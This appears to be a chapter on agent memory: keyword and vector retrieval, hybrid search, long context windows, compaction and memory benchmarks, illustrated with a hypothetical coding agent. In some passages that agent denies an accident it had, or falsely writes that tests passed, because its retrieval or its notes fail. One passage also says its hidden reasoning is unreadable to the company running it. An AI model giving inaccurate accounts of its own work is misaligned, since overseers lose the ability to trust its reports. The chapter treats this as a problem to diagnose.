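Even when training removes the failure, the model may not have learned one fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary training gave almost 0% accuracy on reversals that the model hadn't seen. When they instead hid some of the words in each training sentence and had the model reconstruct the full text, a four-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 45.0% of the reversed questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy went back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

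Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity when it recalled a fact in each direction. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reversal from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stored the two directions separately, although the classifier could only detect linear relationships, so a nonlinear link is possible.

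### Entering a text index from either end

A full-text index doesn't have this problem, because it lists a record under every word the record contains. It lists "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" under both "Hawthorne" and "Melodies", so a search for either word returns the whole sentence. The sentence is then in the model's context, where the model can easily reverse it.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested the second half of this process. They trained small models from scratch on relations between 1,000 made-up entities and kept 200 reversed relations out of the training data. The models answered almost none of the 200 from their weights. They did very well when the researchers put the training text with the forward relation into the context, along with some irrelevant texts.

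The researchers chose the relevant text themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a real search would have found it. The models also had to be trained to use that text. Without training examples that contained a relation and its reversal together, they got only about 12% of the reversals right, even with the relevant text in their context.

A lorebook finds entries by their keys, so it can still work in only one direction. In SillyTavern's example, mentioning Bessie brings up both entries, but mentioning Rufus brings up only the fact that he is a dog. Their friendship is recorded in Bessie's entry, which contains his name but doesn't have "Rufus" as a key. Whoever wrote the entries could fix this by adding a key, whereas fixing a one-way fact in a model's weights takes further training.

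### Finding facts about the agent

Questions about an agent often contain few useful search words. The engineer says "you" where the notes use "I", so the two don't match. Changing "you" to "I" in the query would barely affect the ranking, even though "I" marks a statement as being about the agent. If 990 of the 1,000 notes contain "I", its IDF is about 0.01, compared with 4.66 for "rollback".

The agent's access to its own history therefore depends on the words used in the conversation. Suppose someone asks, "Have you ever deleted anything by accident?" The note from Priya's session records the 300 lost rows, but it contains neither "deleted" nor "accident", so a search for those words misses it, and the agent may say no. An hour later, someone asks the agent to turn off the consistency check again. Those words match the note, and the agent warns that it lost 300 rows the last time. Its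 weights and its store are the same in both conversations, but it can report the mistake only in the second.

A denial from such an agent is therefore weak evidence that it made no mistakes. Someone who wants to know about its mistakes should try several wordings of the question, or search the notes directly for words like "lost", "failed" and "restored".

The agent can make later searches easier by using the same words whenever it writes the same kind of note. If every commitment starts with "PROMISE:", a single search will find them all, including the April note about the revert tool. The question about migrations also becomes easier to answer if the agent always records times in the form "Estimated 2 hours, took 5". Grep prints every match, so one pattern can return the figures for all 26 migrations that have them, and the agent doesn't have to rely on the five notes that best match the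 question.

The model that searches has to know these labels, so the scaffold should include them in its standing instructions. The labels also work only for facts the agent recognised as important when it wrote the note. In Priya's session, the agent might have put the promise under "PROMISE:" and the times under "Estimated", but left the lost rows in an ordinary sentence because it had already restored them.

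## Recall by meaning and by repeated search

A search for "deleted" or "accident" misses the note about the 300 lost rows. Vector retrieval, which uses embeddings to compare meanings, has a good chance of finding it.

### Ranking notes by closeness

The software splits the notes into passages and stores an embedding of each one. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and inserts the *k* passages with the closest embeddings into the context. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 256 tokens that overlap by 32. At that size, each of the coding agent's 300-word notes would become two passages.

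The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Here **q** is the question's embedding and **d** is the passage's. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose each note is a single passage and the engineer asks whether the rollback script is on schedule. The question's embedding is (3, 4, 0).

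| Note | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| March: promised the rollback script before the March release | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| April: agreed to deliver the revert tool in April | (4, 4, 2) | 28 / (5 × 6) = 0.93 |
| Undid a change to the website's login page | (2, 1, 2) | 10 / (5 × 3) = 0.67 |
| Priya prefers small code changes | (0, 3, 4) | 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48 |

The April note scored zero in the keyword search and now ranks second. If *k* is 2, the agent reads both promises and can give the new date. If *k* is 1, it reads only the March note and gives the old date, because cosine similarity doesn't measure whether one promise replaced the other.

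Sen and colleagues point out that matching by meaning also brings in passages that share the question's topic without answering it. A note that says Priya accidentally deleted a table would closely match the question about the agent's accidents. The model has to read the note to see that it describes someone else's mistake.

Many systems check the results of a vector search with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. Scoring every passage in a large store this way would be too slow, so the cross-encoder only scores those the vector search ranked highest. Bao and colleagues gave it the top 128 and kept 15. On MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests, leaving out the cross-encoder lowered the overall score from 48.3% to 44.4%. Keeping anywhere from 5 to 60 passages made little difference, but keeping only one lowered the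 score by 11.7 points, and keeping 120 lowered it by 14.6.

### Adding recency and importance

A store with thousands of entries may have many that are about equally close to the question. *Generative Agents*, the 2023 simulation of a small town, ranked its characters' memories by three measures:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency}+\alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance}+\alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

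Recency is $0.995^h$, where *h* is the number of in-game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when it creates the memory. For example, tidying a room gets 2 and asking someone on a date gets 8. Relevance is cosine similarity. The software rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with all three weights α set to 1.

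Suppose the coding agent used this score, with time counted in real hours, and someone asked it to turn off the consistency check. Two notes mention the check. In the table, importance ratings across the store range from 1 to 10, and cosine similarities range from 0.30 to 0.80.

| | Lost 300 rows with the check off | Check passed, nothing to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Last retrieved | 60 days ago | 2 hours ago |
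| Recency | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Importance | 8, rescaled to 0.78 | 2, rescaled to 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.80, rescaled to 1.00 | 0.70, rescaled to 0.80 |
| Score | 1.78 | 1.90 |

The trivial note ranks above the warning, and a few more like it from the same morning could push the warning out of the context. A recency weight below about 0.88 would reverse the order, so the ranking depends on a number the developer has to choose. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme, whose released code sets every weight to 1.

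The decay rate also suits a short simulation better than a long job. After 30 days without retrieval, a memory's recency score falls to 0.03, so the score barely distinguishes a two-month-old note from one written a year ago. Because the clock restarts whenever the software retrieves a memory, notes that people often ask about stay easy to find while others become harder to find.

The characters in the town also got their identities from this store. Each started with a one-paragraph description, which the software split into separate memories. John Lin's memories, for example, included a record that he keeps a pharmacy, alongside his observations of the day.

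*Memories for Virtual AI Characters* (Landwehr, Varis Doggett and Weber, 2023) describes a system that helps characters remember facts about themselves, their world and their past experiences. The system condenses raw text into short memories, retrieves the relevant ones and uses them to write the character's reply. According to a check based on GPT-4, the replies were factually accurate and matched the retrieved memories. This is an early case of a language model answering questions about "itself" by search, though that self was fictional. An author's text determines the facts about a fictional character, such as how many sisters she has, but the coding agent's notes about itself can be wrong, so an answer that matches them perfectly may still be false.

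### Groups of records that a search cannot return together

An embedding has to represent everything in a passage with one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this limits which groups of records a search can return. Take a store of *n* records, and suppose that for every possible group of *k* records there must be some query that ranks exactly that group at the top. Each record in the group must also score at least 2γ higher than every record outside it. If all embeddings have length 1, the number of dimensions *d*, meaning how many numbers each embedding contains, must satisfy

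$$d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof works by counting. Every group needs its own query embedding, and the required gap in scores forces the embeddings for any two groups to be at least 2γ apart. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ points that far apart. If there are more groups than that, some of them have no query that returns them.

For 1,000 notes and a γ of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, returning every possible pair takes at least 6 dimensions. Returning every possible group of 40, the number of migrations in the coding agent's notes, takes at least 69. Many embeddings have 1,024 dimensions or more, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out the agent finding all 40 migrations. The true requirement is higher because the formula ignores the difficulty of learning embeddings from text. Weller and colleagues also tested embeddings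 without text, adjusting their numbers directly to fit the right answers. Covering all pairs of 100 records still took more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. Without the required gap in scores, and with unlimited numerical precision, about 2*k* dimensions would be enough for any number of records.

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test real embedding models. It has 50,000 short texts, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has exactly two correct texts. The correct texts are all about the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. The table shows recall, the share of correct texts that a search returned.

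| Search method | Top 100 of 50,000 texts | Top 2 of 46 texts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several embeddings per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever, the best model with one embedding per text | 18.9% | 54.3% |

Keyword search did well because the queries and the texts use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and it did worse than most of the embedding models. The score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

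The theorem doesn't fully explain the poor results. Directly adjusted embeddings could return all the pairs among the 46 texts with only 12 dimensions, but models with thousands of dimensions failed. Training an embedding model on similar questions hardly helped. Whatever the cause, developers can't count on a vector search to return every set of notes a question might call for. For example, the notes that answer "In which sessions did you both miss an estimate and restore a backup?" may have nothing else in common. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 LIMIT queries correctly when it read the 46 texts directly.

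### Using both kinds of search

Since keyword and vector search fail on different questions, many systems run both. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge the two lists, gives a note $1/(60+r)$ points for position *r* on each list and adds up the points. In the rollback example, the March note comes first on both lists and gets 0.033. The April note comes second by meaning but isn't on the keyword list, so it gets 0.016. A note that came second by keyword and fiftieth by meaning would get 0.025 and outrank the April note. Fusion favours notes that both searches find, which is a disadvantage when the useful note uses different words from the query. A cross-encoder can correct this by rescoring the top notes from each list.

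*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compared retrieval methods across several ways of writing memories. Average accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with cosine similarity and 77.2% with a hybrid method that ran both searches and then rescored the results. In the simplest system, the hybrid method cut failures caused by retrieval from 35.3% to 11.4%. Failures to use the retrieved text properly stayed between 4% and 8% with every method.

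By contrast, grep mostly beat vector search in Sen and colleagues' experiments. In Chronos, its lead in the first experiment ranged from 6.9 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 23.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One likely reason is that the models wrote their own search patterns and could try again if a pattern found nothing. The questions also often asked for exact dates, counts or phrases, which favours grep. With Claude Opus 4.6, though, vector search rose from 83.6% in the first experiment to 92.2% on the full histories in the second, where it beat grep.

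*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested whether the better method for a search of program code can be predicted in advance. BM25 beat vector search on between a fifth and a quarter of the queries, but neither trained classifiers nor language models were clearly better than chance at identifying those queries. Running both searches avoids having to guess. The choice of method also mattered less when a coding agent did the searching. With the same language model, the agent's rate of editing exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04 between search tools, but it ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across setups with different models.

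### Following links and searching again

A store can also contain links between notes. When the software finds a note, it also retrieves the notes linked to it, much as one lorebook entry can trigger another. If the agent had linked its April note to the March one with the label "replaces", a search that found either note would retrieve both, so the agent would have the new date even if the April note shared no words with the question.

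This depends on having the right links. When Bao and colleagues added notes from an automatically built graph to their vector search, the overall score on MemoryAgentBench fell by 5.8 points. Most of the loss came from questions about conflicting facts, where the score fell from 46.0% to 26.5%. A "replaces" link should help with those questions, so a link that only marks two notes as related may do more harm than good.

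A more flexible approach lets the model read the first results and then decide whether to search again. Suppose the coding agent searches for "settlement" and finds a note from last spring, "Renamed ledger-sync to settlement". It can then search for "ledger-sync" and find the twelve older notes, which the first search missed.

Wang and Dong (2026), in *MGRetrieval*, compared two forms of repeated search with a single search. In MemR³, an earlier system, the language model writes each new query based on what it has found so far. Wang and Dong's system chooses keywords from a list it built from the stored memories. It starts with memories that match all the chosen keywords and moves on to those that match fewer, for up to four rounds. After each round, the model keeps the useful memories and judges whether it has enough to answer.

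| Method | F1 score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single vector search | 34.6 | 3.3 |
| MemR³ | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| MGRetrieval | 42.8 | 7.0 |

F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The scores are averages over two Qwen models. MemR³ hardly improved on a single search with these models, and it did worse with one of them. With GPT-4o it scored 46.2, against 39.7 for a single search, so the benefit of repeated search seems to depend on how well the model writes its next query. Some of MGRetrieval's lead may come from its last step, which rewrites the answer to match the test's expected style.

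*MemRetriever* (2026) tested model-directed search on LongMemEval. A language model judge scored answer quality at 0.772 when a vector search returned five memories, and at 0.834 when DeepSeek-v4-Pro directed the search. The top five results from the directed search contained about the same share of the relevant memories as those from the vector search (91.0% against 91.5%), but the top three contained more, so better ordering may explain part of the improvement.

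### Questions about tendencies

A search that returns the top *k* results suits questions that a few records can answer, but the engineer's question about underestimating migrations needs all 26 that have figures. Of those, 11 (42%) overran. Suppose *k* is 15 and the search ranks all 11 overruns first, because those notes mention underestimating. The agent then reads 11 overruns among 15 migrations and concludes that it underestimates 73% of the time. A larger *k* brings the figure closer to 42%, but it's only right once the search has returned all 26, and the results don't show how many are missing.

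*MEMTIER* (2026) reports that on questions that needed information from several sessions, the top two entries from this kind of search lacked the answer 96% of the time. Two entries is very few for such questions, though, and most systems return more.

Bao and colleagues' results show how much of the problem comes from the search. Using MEME, a test of memory for changing facts, they compared questions about a single stored fact with questions that combine several. The figures below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

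| What the model received | Recalling one fact | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found by vector search and a cross-encoder | 100% | 21% |
| The whole history | 97% | 59% |
| Only the relevant evidence | 99% | 63% |

The search worked perfectly for questions about single facts but poorly for questions that combined several. Even when the model received exactly the right evidence, it got more than a third of the combined questions wrong, so the agent might still miscount its migrations after finding all of them. A program would count them more reliably.

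Reflections, the general statements that a model writes from several records, are one way around this, because a search using the question can find the conclusion directly. *Generative Agents* asked Klaus, a student in the simulated town, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, he chose Maria, because the store now included the conclusion that they both cared about research. Counting meetings would have wrongly favoured Wolfgang because it doesn't capture shared interests.

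Each reflection in that system also cites the records behind it. A note in the coding agent's store that reads "I underestimate migrations (because of notes 112, 340 and 671)" is much easier to check than the bare claim. But the system uses its ordinary search to collect that evidence. If the search returns mostly records of overruns, the agent will write a biased conclusion and cite real notes to support it.

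A structured table avoids the search. In Du's example, a database query for every failure involving a particular service in the last seven days returns all the matching rows, not just the most similar ones. The coding agent could keep a table with one row per migration and columns for the service, the estimate and the actual time. A short query would then count the overruns and the rows with missing figures, so the agent could also report how incomplete its evidence is.

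However, someone has to choose the columns in advance. If an engineer asks whether the agent tends to explain risks clearly, no column will help, and the agent will have to read the notes.

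## Very long context windows as memory

An agent that could read all its notes at once wouldn't need to search them. The coding agent's 1,000 notes come to about 400,000 tokens, and several current models can read more than twice that many, so the scaffold could load the whole store at the start of a session. The model would then find what it needs through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier parts of the context to where the model is writing.

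### Attention as a soft lookup

The usual form of attention comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what the current position is looking for, the key is what other positions match against, and the value is the information the token can pass on. The output at position *t* is a weighted mixture of the values so far:

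$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{ti}\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad w_{ti}=\frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp\left(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_t$ is the current query, $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is how many numbers each key contains. The product of a query and a key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, gives a matching score. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

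Suppose the model has written "The rollback script is due in" and is about to give the month. The scores in this example are invented.

| Earlier token | Score | Weight with one unrelated token | Weight with 1,000 unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "April" in the newer note | 4 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| "March" in the older note | 3 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated tokens | 0 each | 0.01 | 0.93 in total |

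Attention works as a soft lookup because it gives every earlier token some weight, whereas a vector search returns only a fixed number of passages. It needs no separate index because the model computes a key for each token as it reads and compares each new query with all of them. Zhoubian and colleagues call this a content-addressable working memory, since the model finds information by its content. The model repeats the process in many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in each. In the later layers, a token's key also reflects the text before it, so the key for "April" could indicate that the month is part of a promise.

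The last column of the table shows one reason long contexts are hard to use. The weights always add up to 1, so unrelated text can take weight away from the relevant note. With 400,000 unrelated tokens, "April" would need a score of about 12.9 to get half the weight. Training can produce scores that high, and doubling the unrelated text raises the required score by only 0.7. Dilution therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on context length.

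The model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Five notes of 400 tokens take about 2 million comparisons for each set of keys, while all 1,000 notes take about 80 billion. The server also has to hold the keys and values in memory while the model runs.

Some designs reduce the computation that long contexts require. Sparse attention compares each query with only some of the keys, and state-space models compress everything they have read into a fixed-size record. Zhoubian and colleagues note that these designs often perform worse. Developers are still working on the problem. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, reported the launch of one long-context model in December 2026.

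### How much fits in a window

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's one-million-token limit covers input and output together, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its figures from the developers' pages, lists 1.05 million tokens for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and one million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

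The coding agent writes about 71 notes a month, or 28,600 tokens. If it runs on GPT-6 Astra and sets aside 122,000 tokens of input for instructions, code and tool outputs, the remaining 800,000 tokens would hold 28 months of notes, twice what the company has now.

A long window can hold years of notes the agent chose to write, but raw transcripts would fill it much sooner. If an average session is 100,000 tokens, the same space holds eight sessions, which the agent completes in less than three working days.

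Sending every note also costs more than retrieving a few. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Without caching, sending all 1,000 notes once would cost $8, while sending five retrieved notes would cost two cents. An agent resends its context at every step, so a 50-step session would incur that charge 50 times. Caching cuts each repeat to 80 cents, but the repeats still add up to about $40. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost less because Anthropic charges the same $8 per million tokens across the whole window, TecAdmin reports.

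### The length a model uses well

A model may accept a million tokens and still miss things in them. Liu and colleagues showed a version of this problem in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), using models that are now several generations old. They gave the models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or end. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse with the answer in the middle than with no documents at all.

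Developers often tested long contexts by hiding one sentence in a long unrelated text and asking about it. This test is fairly easy if the question and the sentence share words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the shared words. In one example, the hidden sentence is about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the relevant sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores.

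The coding agent faces a similar problem when someone asks whether it has deleted anything by accident and its note mentions 300 lost rows. The model doesn't have to search for the note if it is already in the context, but it still has to connect the lost rows to the question about deletion.

In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models and found that their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Performance fell further when the input included passages on the same topic as the answer, such as the old March note for a question about the rollback script. Hong and colleagues worked at Chroma, which makes a database for vector search and so has an interest in the result, but other tests from that period also found that accuracy fell as the input got longer.

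OpenAI's version of the multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) test checks whether a model can tell similar items apart in a long conversation. The user in the conversation makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the assistant writes a different text each time. The model must then reproduce one of these texts, for instance the third, and is scored on how closely its answer matches the original. The hardest version has eight texts for the same request. The target is always an earlier reply from the assistant, so the task is close to asking an agent what it said the third time it gave an estimate for a migration.

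The table gives results for that version. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor. The others come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September model.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

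The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI might have solved one of the persistent problems with long contexts. The results disprove the claim that models with million-token windows can't reliably tell similar items apart near the limit. The coding agent's 400,000 tokens of notes fall within the range where GPT-6 Astra made no errors.

Progress hasn't been steady, though. CodingFleet reports a score of 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 32.2% for its successor, Opus 4.7. An agent could therefore get worse at using the same notes when a company switches it to a newer model.

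MRCR also leaves open the problem that *NoLiMa* measured, because MRCR's questions name the kind of text and the topic, which gives the model words to match. A near-perfect score shows that the model can find the third poem about tapirs, but it is weaker evidence that the model will connect "deleted by accident" with "lost 300 rows". OpenAI's announcement includes no other long-context test.

Google has published a result on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can combine many facts. The prompt contains a long list of links between made-up points, and the model has to follow them, for example to find every point within a certain number of steps. NDTV Profit reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens. This is encouraging for questions about tendencies, which also depend on many scattered records. But the links in GraphWalks all have the same form,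 while the coding agent records its estimates in different ways and sometimes not at all. Both companies also ran these tests on their own models, so independent results would help.

### Clearing old tool results

An agent working on a long task can still fill its context window. *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide by Isabella He (2026), gives the example of a research agent that reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The documents alone add about 329,000 tokens to its context.

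One remedy is to clear old tool results, replacing the text of each with a short placeholder but keeping the record that the model made the call. Anthropic's default settings start clearing at 100,000 tokens and keep the last three results. If the research agent had just read all eight documents, it would lose the text of the first five, or about 205,000 tokens. It would still have a record of reading them and could open them again.

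Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported in 2025 that clearing old content from the context window improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and by 39% when the agent could also save notes to files. In a test with 100 turns of web searching, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. These are Anthropic's own figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may gain less because they handle long contexts better.

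Clearing a tool result is safest when the agent can get the same result again. A document will usually still be there, but a test's output depends on the state of the system when it runs. After the coding agent lost 300 rows, a query would have shown that they were missing. If the software cleared that result and the agent repeated the query after restoring the backup, the new result would show no sign of the mistake. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, and tests and database queries are good candidates when an agent has to account for its work.

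### Compaction and lost reasoning

Compaction replaces a long stretch of context with a shorter summary so the agent can keep working. Unlike clearing, it affects everything in the conversation, including the user's messages, the model's replies and any earlier summaries. Anthropic's compaction starts by default at 150,000 tokens, less than a sixth of a million-token window, so a developer who wants the agent to keep more of its history in context has to raise that threshold.

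A summary tends to preserve results better than the reasons behind them. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Suppose the coding agent finds that an import is slow, suspects the network, rules it out with a test, and then turns off the consistency check. The summary might read "Import was slow, so turned off the consistency check." The agent may then waste time testing the network again. If an engineer asks whether it considered other causes, it can only guess from the summary, and another model with the same summary could guess just as well.

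Developers can tell the summariser what to keep. Isabella He recommends replacing the default instructions with ones suited to the agent's work, and her guide includes questions for testing what survives compaction. The payments company could test its agent by asking about promises, failed attempts and rejected explanations before and after compaction. Any answer that changed would show what the instructions need to cover.

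In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex. GPT-6 Astra can carry notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows, including messages and tool outputs that the notes leave out. This preserves the original record, but the model has to detect that something is missing and come up with a search that will find it.

Many models write intermediate reasoning before they reply, and part of it may never appear in the visible conversation. The developer's software can pass this reasoning back to the model with the next request, sometimes in a form the developer can't read. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface drops this reasoning if the software has edited the earlier conversation, switched to a lower model version or changed the user's account.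 The model can still read what it said and did, but not the reasoning behind it.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, suggest that this loss can be serious. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default software, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9%, for $19,000, with software that kept the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Because the second setup had both features, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. But an agent that keeps its reasoning can still score very well when long conversations are compacted.

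While that unreadable reasoning remains in the context, the model has a limited kind of privileged access. It can use information about its earlier choices that the company running the agent can't see. The model doesn't have this advantage over OpenAI, which monitors its agents' reasoning.

### The whole history in view

With all 1,000 notes in its context, the coding agent doesn't need a cue to bring up the right one. If an engineer asks about *settlement*, the note about the renaming is already there, along with the twelve notes that call the service *ledger-sync*. The agent can also bring up something nobody asked about. If an engineer requests a new migration, the agent can see how long earlier ones took when it makes its estimate, even if neither thought to look for past overruns.

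The agent can also compare records that a single search might not return together, such as those of sessions in which it both missed an estimate and restored a backup. This helps with questions about the agent's identity too, since their answers may depend on several facts together.

Reading every note also makes an agent's denial more informative. If the agent only searches its notes for accidental deletions and finds nothing, it may have used the wrong search terms. If it reads every note and reports no accidents, it could still be wrong, but only because it overlooked a note or never wrote one. A model that uses its whole context window well is less likely to overlook a note, but no window can recover what the notes leave out.

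The same applies to the engineer's question about migrations. All 26 migrations with figures are in the context, so the answer no longer depends on which notes a search ranks highest. The agent can also see that another 14 have no figures, though it could still miscount.

The context lasts only as long as the session, so an agent with a long context window still needs an external store. The next session starts without the notes unless the scaffold loads them again and the company pays to have them reprocessed. The agent also loses anything it worked out by comparing the notes, such as the share of migrations that overran, unless it saves the conclusion.

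Mistakes also stay in the context. If the agent wrongly writes early in a session that all the tests passed, that sentence is still there at every later step. A correction adds a second statement without removing the first, so the model has to give more weight to the right one each time. The old March date causes the same problem in every session that loads all the notes, whereas a search might have left it out.

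The scaffold could delete the mistaken sentence from the conversation. With GPT-6.2, though, that edit would make OpenAI's interface drop the stored reasoning, so the agent would lose part of the record of how it reached its other conclusions. It would also no longer see that it had made the mistake. Adding a clearly marked correction next to the original keeps the reasoning and the record of the mistake, but the model can still read the error.

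## What memory adds to an agent's performance

Memory could help the coding agent answer questions about earlier sessions, such as when it promised the rollback script. It could also help the agent learn from earlier work, for example by leaving the consistency check on during the next migration. The first ability doesn't guarantee the second, since an agent may describe a past mistake correctly when asked and still repeat it. Researchers mostly test the two abilities separately.

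### Questions about past conversations

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, introduced the 500-question test that Rusu and colleagues and Sen and colleagues later used. They started from 164 attributes of an imaginary user, such as belongings and life events. A language model generated questions about these, and people filtered and rewrote them. The model then wrote both sides of conversations that revealed each answer indirectly. For example, the user might mention having just bought a car while asking for help with insurance. People edited these conversations, and software mixed them with unrelated ones to make a history of about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in the longer version.

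Some questions ask for a fact that the user or the assistant mentioned in one session. Others ask about the user's preferences, facts from several sessions, facts that changed, or dates. Thirty questions have a false premise, so the system should reply that it doesn't know.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the questions correctly with the shorter history in its context and 87.0% with only the relevant sessions. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the shorter version, comparing the full history with a plain search of the original conversations and with eleven dedicated memory systems.

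| What the model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 9.0% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| The whole history | 58.6% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| Original passages, one round of search | 70.2% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Original passages, two rounds of search | 72.2% | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Memories from the best of the eleven systems | 71.0% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Memories from the worst of the eleven systems | 31.8% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
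| Only the relevant evidence | 73.4% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

All eleven systems did worse than two rounds of plain search, whichever model answered the questions. They answered some questions that plain search missed, but failed on more that it got right. He et al. traced these failures to two causes. Some systems dropped or distorted facts when they wrote their memories. Others kept the facts but split them up, reworded them or mixed them with unrelated material, which made them harder to find.

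Dedicated memory systems did somewhat better on tests that need more than direct recall. On one of these tests, MINT-Eval, the PlugMem system scored 37.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 34.5% for two rounds of search. Giving the model the whole history did best, at 39.7%.

He and colleagues also had one model build the memories and another answer from them. With many of the systems, changing the answering model affected accuracy more than it did with plain search. The payments company made a similar change in the ninth month, when it replaced the agent's model and kept the notes.

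LongMemEval's shorter version is now too easy to separate the best systems. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) recounted released results and got 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500. It also found no evidence of a difference between its two strongest setups. The benchmark's 115,000-token histories also fit in a million-token context window, so a high score may show only that the model reads long contexts well.

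### Questions about past work

A newer benchmark, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using far more text than any current model can read at once. It contains records of agents doing tasks on an online shop, its administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a business software platform. The smaller version has 100 records totaling about 25 million tokens, and the larger has about 500 records totaling 115 million.

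People wrote the 451 questions, which cover what a page contains, how it responds to an action, the steps of common tasks, and recurring problems. Each question about a recurring problem is a message and screenshot from an inexperienced colleague. Some questions also test whether the system notices an assumption that is true of other websites but false of this one. Many of the answers appear only in records of failed attempts. Without the records, the best leading model Wu and colleagues tried scored 14.1%.

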